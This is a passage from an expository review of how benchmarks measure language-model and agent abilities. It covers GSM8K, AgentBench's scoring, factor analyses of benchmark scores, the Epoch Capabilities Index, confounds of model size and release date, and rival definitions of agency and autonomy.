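GSM8K is closer to a composite construct with a single score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) compared its problems to those of LogiQA, which requires both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They wrote that the main difficulty of GSM8K likewise lies in interpreting the question properly and reasoning through the steps, but they scored only the final answer. They also gave their models a calculator because the models often made arithmetic errors.

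A wrong answer may therefore come from misreading, bad reasoning or, without the calculator, bad arithmetic. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much reading and reasoning each problem demands. They also suggest having models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring software evaluates, so that differences in arithmetic don't affect the results.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, also tested setting up a problem separately from calculating the answer. One problem asks how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of work at $12 an hour. One version gave the models the full problem to solve, another asked only for the expression 12 × (50/60), and a third supplied the expression and asked for its value. A fourth version replaced the numbers with letters. When the models had to answer immediately, they were better at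 setting up the expression than at calculating its value.

Writing out the reasoning first raised accuracy on the full problems by an average of 62.8 percentage points across four models. It raised accuracy in pure calculation by 58.7 points, but accuracy in setting up the expression by only 17.6 points with numbers and 6.7 with letters. Writing out the steps had mainly improved the models' arithmetic, though someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded that it had greatly improved their reasoning. These models were small and far weaker than today's, but any benchmark that scores only final answers leaves the same ambiguity.

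Cheng and colleagues also looked for the two skills inside Llama 3 8B. On simple problems, the model appeared to select the operation in its middle layers and calculate the answer a few layers later. When they replaced its internal representation of an addition with one of a subtraction, the answer changed from 8 (5 + 3) to 2 (5 − 3). This is better evidence of separate parts than a correlation between scores, because the researchers changed one step and the other still worked.

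Even so, their two parts differ from those Cobbe and colleagues named. Setting up an expression takes both reading and reasoning, so a model that fails at it may have misread the question or reasoned badly. Researchers divide school arithmetic differently, so it is not surprising that they also disagree about agents.

### AgentBench

Bean and colleagues' example of a composite construct comes from *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), one of the first attempts to test language models as agents in many different settings. *AgentBench* lists different sub-abilities from the review. It names five core abilities: following instructions, coding, acquiring knowledge, logical reasoning, and commonsense grounding (roughly, knowing how everyday things work). Its conclusion gives a third list, which includes analysis, planning, carrying out plans, using tools and self-reflection.

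The tests themselves are organised by environment. There are eight of these, with 1,091 test problems in all.

| Environment | Example of a task | What counts | Problems | Average score of 27 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Count the non-empty folders in a directory | Tasks completed | 144 | 10.8 |
| Database | Find how many medals a country won | Tasks completed | 300 | 13.0 |
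| Knowledge graph | Find cyclones similar to a given hurricane | Overlap with the correct answer | 150 | 13.9 |
| Card game | Beat an opponent with a team of fish | Games won | 20 | 12.0 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Share of the plot uncovered | 50 | 3.5 |
| Household | Clean a bar of soap and put it on the counter | Tasks completed | 50 | 13.0 |
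| Web shopping | Buy a redwood-coloured bedspread for under $70 | Match with the request | 200 | 30.7 |
| Web browsing | Find a popular forum post and upvote it | Correct steps | 177 | 11.6 |

A plain average would have favoured models that were good at web shopping, where scores were generally high. Liu and colleagues therefore divided a model's score in each environment by the average score there, and then took the mean:

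overall score = (1/8) × Σ(sⱼ / mⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the model's score in environment j and mⱼ is the average score of the 27 models in that environment. A model that is average in every environment gets 1. The weights reflect how difficult each environment was for the 27 models, not how much the environment matters to agentic ability, so one extra point on the puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the total as one extra point in web shopping.

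AgentBench reports a total score and a score for each environment, but no score for any of the five core abilities. The environment scores can't be used as ability scores, because each environment draws on several abilities. For example, Liu and colleagues write that the knowledge graph environment requires language understanding, planning and tool use. Reviewers could reasonably disagree about whether AgentBench measures its elements separately, because it does so for environments but not for abilities.

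Their analysis of failures gives more information about the abilities involved. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended because the model's output had the wrong format, and models could not retry. Even GPT-4 once explained at length how to update a table but did not issue the command in the required form. In the household environment, the software replaced badly formatted output with the most similar permitted action. Formatting therefore affected the database score much more than the household score, although both count equally in the total.

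In the 2023 results, which are now out of date, GPT-4 came first with an overall score of 4.01, and the best openly available model, CodeLlama 34B, reached 0.96. Vicuna 13B was close behind with 0.93, but the two models were better at different tasks. CodeLlama scored 23.5 on the knowledge graph and 0.7 on the puzzles, while Vicuna scored 9.4 and 8.0.

The benchmark has also changed while keeping its name. The current version in THUDM's *AgentBench* repository, from October 2025, supports only five of the environments and omits the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. Unless the environments are interchangeable indicators of one ability, the new version measures something narrower than the original did.

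In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained openly available models on those five environments, where the models then beat GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. They also report that the training carried over to a separate test of calling software functions. But because the models were trained and tested in the same five environments, their higher scores there are weak evidence that they were better agents in general.

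### Why authors still report one number

The simplest reason is the time and money that testing takes. Liu and colleagues limited the size of AgentBench because long interactions take time, and the test set already required about 13,000 calls to a model. Agents have since taken on much larger tasks. In *UnityBench-Mini3D* (2026), where agents build three-dimensional games, one leading agent cost about $8 per task and another about $25. At those prices, testing five sub-abilities with 100 tasks each would cost roughly $4,000 for the first agent and $12,400 for the second.

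A ranking is much cheaper to produce than a profile. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) repeatedly drew 15 tasks at random from each of several agent benchmarks and compared the resulting ranking with the full one. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.932, at an estimated saving of 82%. But scores based on 15 tasks are too unstable to give a dependable profile. A stable ranking may also measure the wrong thing, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* does not claim that the full ranking is valid.

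Leaderboards add to the pressure to report a single score, since a public ranking needs one column to sort by. According to *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), that score might estimate success on the tasks in the test, success on some other mix of tasks, or usefulness after allowing for cost and speed. A single score can also hide differences that matter to users. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) cites a comparison of agents whose overall scores were similar but whose clarity scores differed by 31 percentage points. Publishing the component scores next to the total, as Liu and colleagues did with their environments, would help, although people mostly repeat the total.

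The hardest obstacle is that an agent's abilities are difficult to isolate. Cheng and colleagues could test one part alone by giving a model a finished expression and asking for its value, but an agent's planning, memory and tool use affect one another at every step. Some later benchmarks do try to score them separately. One reason Liu and colleagues did not is that earlier research on databases had concentrated on single procedures, such as translating a question into a database query, and they wanted to see whether a model could do the whole job.

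One of Liu and colleagues' household runs shows how hard it is to tell which part failed. GPT-3.5 had to find a bar of soap, clean it and put it on the counter. It made a sensible plan and looked in the first cabinet, but then made no further progress before the run ended. Liu and colleagues conclude that it lost track of its plan. But in the published log, GPT-3.5 repeatedly issues a command to examine cabinet 2, and the environment returns a message that cabinet 1 is closed. Perhaps the software had replaced a command that wasn't allowed with the most similar one that was. In that case GPT-3.5 was still following its plan, and its mistake was trying to examine cabinet 2 without walking to it first.

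## Do benchmark scores point to one general ability or to several?

One run rarely shows which of an agent's abilities failed. Researchers can instead test many models on many benchmarks and see which scores rise and fall together. If models that do well in mathematics also do well in coding, reading and science, one general ability might explain the pattern. If the scores form clusters, there may be several abilities. The usual tool is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. Studies of language models have found anything from one factor to eight, partly because they used different tests and partly because they analyzed the scores differently.

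### From a table of scores to factors

Factor analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The analyst rescales every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't count for more than the others, and then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations. The aim is to reproduce them from a few unobserved variables, called factors. For each model,

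x = Lf + e

x is the list of the model's scores, and f is the list of its values on the factors. L is a table of loadings, one for each benchmark on each factor, and e is the part of each score specific to that benchmark. With only one factor, this is the reflective equation again.

Suppose there are two independent factors, reasoning and knowledge, and a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on reasoning and 0.3 on knowledge. A model that is one standard deviation above average in reasoning and half a standard deviation below average in knowledge should score 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × (−0.5), or 0.65 standard deviations above average. The two factors account for 0.8² + 0.3², or 73%, of the variation in mathematics scores. If a science benchmark has loadings of 0.5 on reasoning and 0.7 on knowledge, the two benchmarks should correlate at 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.61. In practice the loadings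 are unknown, so researchers use software to find the ones whose implied correlations come closest to the observed ones.

Many sets of loadings fit the same correlations equally well. Suppose a mathematics test has loadings of 0.7 on a general factor and 0.3 on a second factor that contrasts mathematics with knowledge, while a knowledge test has loadings of 0.7 and −0.3. The implied correlation between the tests is 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40. The analyst can "rotate" this solution into a mathematics factor and a knowledge factor. The mathematics test then has loadings of 0.71 and 0.28 on these factors, and the knowledge test has loadings of 0.28 and 0.71. The implied correlation is still 0.40, but there is no longer a general factor. Analysts usually choose a rotation that gives each factor a few large loadings, because such factors are easier to name.

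Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most across models, then the next such sum that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Because it leaves out e, it in effect assumes, as Kearns points out, that no benchmark has errors of its own, such as those from a confusing instruction or an awkward answer format. The omission also inflates the percentages of variation that researchers often report. If five benchmarks all correlate at 0.6, a single factor accounts for 60% of the variation in their scores, but the first principal component accounts for 68% because it also absorbs some of what is peculiar to each benchmark.

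### How many factors to keep

Analysts use eigenvalues to decide how many factors to keep. A factor's eigenvalue is the amount of variation it accounts for, in units of one benchmark's variation, so the eigenvalues for ten benchmarks add up to 10. The Kaiser rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, since such a factor accounts for more variation than a single benchmark does. Another rule adds factors until together they account for a fixed share of the variation, such as 85%.

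Neither rule accounts for chance. Even unrelated benchmarks will correlate somewhat in a small sample of models, and this produces some eigenvalues above 1. If the scores of 60 models on 44 tasks were random numbers, more than a dozen eigenvalues would pass the Kaiser rule. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. In one version, the analyst shuffles each column of the table separately, which destroys any real relationship between benchmarks, then recalculates the eigenvalues, and repeats both steps thousands of times. The analyst keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than nearly all the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

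The number of factors can depend on the rule used to choose them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed nine models that had scores on the same six benchmarks. The two largest eigenvalues were 3.73 and 1.49, so the Kaiser rule would keep two factors. Parallel analysis kept only one, because 1.49 was below 1.92, the value that the second eigenvalue exceeded in 5% of 10,000 shuffles of the data. A second factor could still exist, because nine models are too few to detect any but a very strong one.

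A large sample has the opposite effect, because chance correlations shrink and parallel analysis keeps smaller factors. Kearns applied it to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and language problems that includes spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects, and the analysis indicated five factors. So the number of factors depends on the number of models sampled as well as on what they can do.

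### Three factors, one factor, eight factors

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) did the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They had no theory of how language models' abilities are organised, so they derived the factors from the data and found three: comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of text) and reasoning. Because their sample was small for this method, they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian version as a check.

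Kearns reports that the sample was 29 models on 34 tasks and that the three-factor model fitted poorly. It scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, for which social scientists usually want at least 0.90. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with the reasoning factor and at 0.43 with the language modelling factor, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors that overlap this much could themselves have a common cause.

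David Ilić and Gilles Gignac published a much larger study in 2024, which Kearns also summarises. They began with 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected to find abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing, and assigned the tests to these in advance. No statistical model based on those groupings fitted the scores acceptably. The model that did fit had a general factor behind every test and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81, and it accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac preferred to call the general factor "achievement" rather than "intelligence" because it resembled accumulated knowledge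 more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

A more recent paper, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), found an even stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it.

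But a factor can only summarise the tests in the analysis. Haznitrama and colleagues also adapted three psychological tests for language models. In one, the model has to find the missing picture in a grid of abstract patterns. Scores on this test correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks, but at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, another benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. The second correlation is based on just six models, so it could easily be wrong. Even so, an analysis that included a dozen such puzzle tests might well have produced two factors.

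At the other extreme, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, which it calls skills. Two language models helped to name them, with names such as "long-document comprehension", "domain QA" and "graduate-level reasoning". Some of the groupings are plausible. TriviaQA is grouped with tasks that involve finding evidence in long texts rather than with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, although both are question-answering tests. Other groupings are harder to interpret. MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, has its highest loading on a factor for fine-grained entailment and bias, which it shares with a test of grammar. No task has a loading stronger than 0.38 on the factor for social and ethical judgment.

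Much of the difference between finding eight factors and finding one comes from method. Maimon and colleagues chose the number of factors with the Kaiser rule and an 85% threshold, which both tend to keep more factors than parallel analysis does in a sample of this size. They also required the skills to be uncorrelated. As in the example with the mathematics and knowledge tests, this can spread a general factor over the others until it is no longer visible. They describe eight as a compromise between statistical support, stability and ease of interpretation, and don't claim that it is the one correct number.

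Maimon and colleagues' tests of stability are better than most. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or vanished, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. An average of principal components reached only 0.28, which supports the choice of factor analysis. But a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86. Maimon and colleagues reply that this agreement depends on a few tasks that happen to resemble what Arena voters like. The eight skills may describe the differences between models better than an average does, but they aren't needed to predict the Arena ranking.

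### Structures specified in advance

The studies by Burnell, Haznitrama, Maimon and their colleagues were exploratory, meaning that the software could connect any benchmark to any factor. *AI Cartography* instead compares six structures specified in advance. It uses the answers of more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard to individual questions in six benchmarks. The benchmarks have too many questions to analyse together, so the researchers repeatedly sampled questions and combined the results.

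The comparison uses two measures, RMSEA and AUC. RMSEA measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better, and researchers often regard 0.06 or less as good. AUC measures how well the structure predicts answers the researchers withheld. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

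| Proposed structure | Misfit (RMSEA) | Prediction (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| A separate ability for each benchmark, all unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability and nothing else | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A general ability that acts through one ability per benchmark (hierarchical) | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| A separate ability for each benchmark, free to correlate | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general ability plus an independent one for each benchmark (bifactor) | 0.05 | 0.95 |
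| The same, but with benchmark abilities free to correlate | 0.04 | 0.77 |

*AI Cartography* favors the bifactor structure, which does well on both measures. The evidence for a general factor comes from the correlations, which the structure with unrelated abilities fits worst. Prediction adds no support, because the structure with unrelated abilities predicts just as well. A model's other answers on a mathematics benchmark, for example, are probably enough to predict its next answer on that benchmark.

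The evidence for the six benchmark abilities is weaker. When the researchers assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures still fitted well, so a good fit doesn't show that the benchmarks' names correspond to real abilities. Some pairs of questions were also more strongly related than any of the structures could explain.

Still, the general factor doesn't fully explain the scores. Models with instruction training, which teaches them to do what a user asks, were 1.82 units higher on the factor specific to IFEval, a test of following instructions. They were 0.22 units lower on the general factor and 1.03 lower on the factor for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. These figures compare existing models, so they don't establish that the training caused the differences. But if one ability determined all the scores, models trained this way should not do much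 better on one benchmark and worse on another.

The choice of structure also affects which models rank at the very top. When the researchers ranked the models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, though about 90% of them stayed in the top 10%.

### A scale with one ability built in

Putting hundreds of models on one scale requires an assumption about their abilities, because most models have not been run on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI bases its assumption on rank correlations, which compare the order of the models on two benchmarks and ignore the sizes of the gaps between scores. It sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other subjects. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs from the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so the order of the models was almost as consistent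 across categories as within them. The individual correlations are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common.

Epoch takes this agreement as a reason to summarise models with one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

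score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. In their 2025 estimates, the original GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with D_b = 2 and α_b = 3, GPT-4 should score about 23% and GPT-5 about 88%.

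The formula contains a single C for each model, so the analysis would produce one number per model even if the data reflected two separate abilities. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number does not fully capture a model's capabilities, and say they made the assumption for simplicity, to see whether it would give useful results.

The assumption matters a great deal because most of the table is empty. It contains 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible total. The program that fits the formula uses the benchmarks that two models share to infer how hard the others are. In the current index, a model needs scores on only four benchmarks, so the numbers for two models can be based on entirely different tests. This does no harm if the benchmarks are interchangeable measures of one ability, but otherwise a model tested mostly on coding may get a high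 number because it is good at coding.

The formula's prediction errors show some specialisation. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted from its general capability, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies concentrate on different abilities. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

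The number also predicts something outside the benchmarks. It accounted for 85% of the variation (R² = 0.85) in the logarithm of METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete. Single benchmarks had a median R² of 0.62. This is some evidence of predictive validity, but both measures rise steadily with time, so they would correlate even if they measured different things.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a highly specialised model may score low despite being very capable in its field. It also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that does better on mathematics benchmarks than on the rest might have a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155. People who use these separate indexes accept that one number is not enough for every purpose.

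### Size and release date

The strongest objection to a general factor in AI models is that it may arise from differences in model age and size. Newer and larger models are better at nearly everything, so benchmark scores will correlate highly in any sample that mixes old and new models, or small and large ones. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children between five and fifteen, because older children have both bigger feet and more words. Epoch gives the example of METR's task-length measure, which covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 would outscore GPT-2 XL on almost any benchmark.

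Krakauer analysed nineteen models that had scores on each of five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science. The first principal component accounted for 90% of the variation. To remove the effect of time, Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and kept only each model's distance from the line. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, though their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variation. A model that was unusually good at mathematics for its release date therefore tended to be good for its date in the other areas too.

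In Krakauer's paper, the first component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise instead of following the same recipe of ever larger models. That may be right, but samples of seven can differ this much by chance. The percentage would also fall if the later models were closer to one another in overall quality.

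Krakauer's argument that models gain one ability at the expense of another is less convincing. After subtracting the first component from the five-benchmark scores, Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. But all five benchmarks had nearly the same weight in the component, so each model's five remainders add up to about zero. If one is high, the others must be low on average. If the remainders vary by equal amounts, their average correlation has to be −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, so the subtraction alone would produce almost exactly this result without any trade-off.

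Kearns examined model size. On the 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score that would be expected from each model's number of parameters. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model.) An ordinary analysis with five factors gave one that dominated, with 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Kearns suspected that it stood mainly for size, and proposed a "structured capabilities model" in which size is a cause of the abilities:

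f = w log n + residual

Here n is the number of parameters and w contains a coefficient for each ability. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ. Kearns also replaced each score s with log[(s − c) / (1 − s)], where c is the score a model would get by guessing, because scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. The new statistical model had two large factors instead of one dominant factor. They accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third factor accounted for 14%.

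Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for model size, but the results support this only weakly. When Kearns transformed the scores without allowing for size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14% of the variation, nearly the same as when size was allowed for. So the transformation, not the allowance for size, apparently split the dominant factor. How the variation divides among factors also depends on the rotation.

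Kearns tested this more directly by predicting scores. In each test, Kearns withheld one task, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used the lower 80% of scores on the withheld task to predict the top 20%. The structured capabilities model had an average error of 1.16 and a method based on principal components 1.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Predictions from size (the number of parameters) alone had an average error of 3.56 and were worse than the structured model's on all 19 tasks. In the ordinary analysis, size accounted for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor, so the factor reflects more than size. Some of the remaining variation may come from the amount and quality of training data, which Kearns did not include.

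It isn't clear that researchers should remove the effect of model size, because having more parameters may make a model more capable. If so, size is a cause of general ability rather than an alternative explanation, and removing its effect removes part of what researchers want to measure. *AI Cartography* reports results consistent with this. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a rise of 1.05 units on the general factor, but with changes of only −0.08 to 0.13 on five of the six benchmark factors. The sixth factor, for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose by 0.52, perhaps because larger models can store more facts.

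Most of these studies also share a limitation that better statistics can't fix. Many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are slightly altered copies of a few original models, so 4,000 entries provide much less information than 4,000 independent models would. The leaderboard stopped accepting models in March 2025. Its organisers said its six benchmarks had become obsolete because they did not assess models' improving reasoning and agentic abilities.

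### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Another way to look for separate abilities is to start with the labels that benchmark authors use, such as reasoning and knowledge, and check the scores for convergent and discriminant validity. Desai and colleagues did this with Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix.

The idea is to measure several traits, each with several methods, and compare all the correlations. Suppose an engineer tests memory and planning, each with multiple-choice questions and with written answers that a language model grades. The two memory tests should correlate strongly despite their different methods, and more strongly with each other than either does with a planning test. If the two multiple-choice tests correlate more strongly than the two memory tests, the scores depend more on the test method than on the ability the engineer meant to measure.

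Existing benchmarks weren't designed together, so they don't form such a neat grid. Desai and colleagues therefore labeled each of their 56 benchmarks, based mostly on what its authors said it measured. Seventeen concerned capabilities, such as knowledge, reasoning and summarization, and 39 concerned safety. They ran the benchmarks on 53 models and then excluded eight, four because the models' scores were too close together and four because of problems with answer format.

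Knowledge and reasoning were not separable. Benchmarks with different capability labels often correlated as strongly as benchmarks with the same label, with summarization as the exception. An analysis of individual questions gave the same result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted withheld answers once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 on average when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks, so a second ability helped no more when the labels differed than when both were reasoning.

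The method can detect a difference where there is one. Models that do well on benchmarks for refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on benchmarks that test whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and modelling the two as separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.062 for such pairs. The method's failure to separate knowledge from reasoning is therefore probably not just due to a lack of sensitivity. Desai and colleagues also got the same result when they analysed models from before and after October 2024 separately, which makes it less likely that the result came only from mixing old models with new ones.

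However, their analysis does not account for a general factor. If overall ability raises every score, benchmarks with different labels will correlate highly even if each also measures something distinct. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest subtracting the first principal component in future work. This would need some care, because the subtraction itself creates negative correlations, as it did in Krakauer's data.

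They also found that whether two benchmarks share a format can predict the correlation between them better than whether they measure the same concept. The benchmarks covered reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and came in three formats: multiple choice, written answers that had to match exactly, and written answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When the formats were reduced to grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer helped predict the correlation. Models' rankings on one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were more similar to their rankings on other multiple-choice tests than to their rankings on refusal benchmarks with written answers.

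This finding raises doubts about any factor analysis that mixes formats. In the study by Maimon and colleagues, for example, the factor for general language understanding consists largely of classification tasks such as detecting paraphrases. The factor for long documents includes several tasks with written answers, which a language model graded. The two factors may reflect different abilities, or they may partly reflect different ways of scoring.

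None of this applies directly to agents. To save computing power, Desai and colleagues excluded every benchmark that requires the model to respond more than once. A refund agent looks something up, reads the result and decides what to do next. If it is bad at keeping track of earlier steps, a test that requires only one response might never reveal it.

### A general factor without a general ability

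Even if a general factor remained after every correction for size, date and format, it would not prove that models have one general ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point about human intelligence in 1916. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent components and that every test draws on a random selection of them.

Imagine 1,000 components, all independent and equally important. A model that is strong on one is no more likely to be strong on any other. Each test draws on a random 600 of them, and a model's score is the sum of its values on those 600. If each component has a variance of 1, each test has a variance of 600. Two tests will share 60% of 60%, or about 360 components, so their covariance is about 360. The expected correlation is then

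360 / √(600 × 600) = 0.6

This model contains no general ability, yet all its tests correlate at about 0.6. More generally, if one test draws on a share p of the components and another on a share q, they correlate at √(pq). A single factor with loadings of √p and √q would produce the same correlation. Factor analysis would therefore yield one factor, and with shares of 60% it would account for 60% of the variation. With shares of 75% it would account for 75%, the figure that Haznitrama and colleagues found for their ten benchmarks.

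Something like this is quite plausible for language models. The components might be facts, procedures and reading habits learned in training. Nearly every benchmark requires a model to understand a question, follow instructions and avoid careless mistakes. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies train them with the well-known benchmarks in mind. Both could make scores rise together even if no single ability underlies them.

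Krakauer also mentions mutualism, a theory that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006. It holds that abilities start out separate, but improving one makes it easier to improve others. A child who reads well learns more science, and knowing some science makes the next book easier to read. Over the years the abilities come to correlate, even though they have no common cause. A language model that gets better at following arguments might likewise learn more from the mathematics in its training text, and that could improve its reading of code.

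Comparing finished models can't distinguish these explanations, because all of them predict positive correlations, but experiments during training might. If mutualism is right, teaching a model more mathematics early on should speed up its later progress in coding. In Thomson's model, the extra mathematics would raise the coding score only to the extent that the two tests use the same components, and it would not make the remaining components easier to learn.

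## What is counted as agentic ability, and how are its parts scored?

Most of the benchmarks in those factor analyses require only a single response from a model, so the factors reveal little about agents. Before researchers can test whether agents' scores reflect one factor or several, they must decide which scores to include, which depends on what counts as agentic ability. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that even "AI agent" has no widely accepted definition. Some researchers treat agency as a matter of degree, some list the parts an agent needs, and others consider only how much work it can finish.

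### Rival definitions

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid drawing a line between agents and other software. They name four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** its actions affect the world without a human in between.
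- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if someone had designed it to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Their example is a literature review. Someone who uses a search engine has to type the queries, choose the papers and write the review. A system that does all of this when given only the topic is more agentic than the search engine, although the task is the same. *The AI Agent Index* adopts these four characteristics.

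Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024 and arrive at a different set of four properties: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. They grade autonomy from 0 to 5, adapting the scale used for self-driving cars. Efficacy is the power to perceive and change an environment, and its grade also depends on how much that environment matters. An agent with complete control of a simulation gets a 3, and so does one that can make only small changes in the physical world. Giving a model new tools or putting it in a different environment can therefore change its profile greatly.

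People who build agents more often define them by their parts. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system driven by a large model and equipped with perception, reasoning, planning, tool use and memory management. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) instead requires that agents act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt how they act. A refund agent that repeats the same rejected command until it runs out of time would hardly meet this definition, because it doesn't adapt to the rejections.

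A third approach does not divide agentic ability into parts. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". METR's task-length measure fits this definition well. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The figure does not depend on how the model completes them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest a similar figure as a rough measure of goal complexity, only one of their four dimensions.

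These definitions can rank the same agents differently. Suppose a shop has one agent that can work out any refund, however complicated, but an employee must approve each payment. Another agent handles only simple refunds under $20 but pays them without approval. The first would do better on a test of planning or completed work. The second has a more direct impact, so it is more agentic on that dimension.

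### Ability, tendency and permission

Much of the disagreement comes from mixing up what a system can do, what it tends to do, and how much freedom people give it. Chan and colleagues' four characteristics include some of each. Long-term planning is mostly an ability, and goal-directedness is closer to a tendency. Directness of impact depends largely on whether people let the system act without human intervention. If the shop removes the employee's approval button, its first agent becomes more agentic without getting better at handling refunds.

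The word "autonomy" is used especially inconsistently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use it to mean a capacity to act without outside direction. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, which makes it a design decision. Their five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They show how an agent could work at different levels with the same model, tools and environment. In their terms, an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) likewise uses separate scales for what an agent can do and what its owner allows it to do. The first informs the second but does not determine it.

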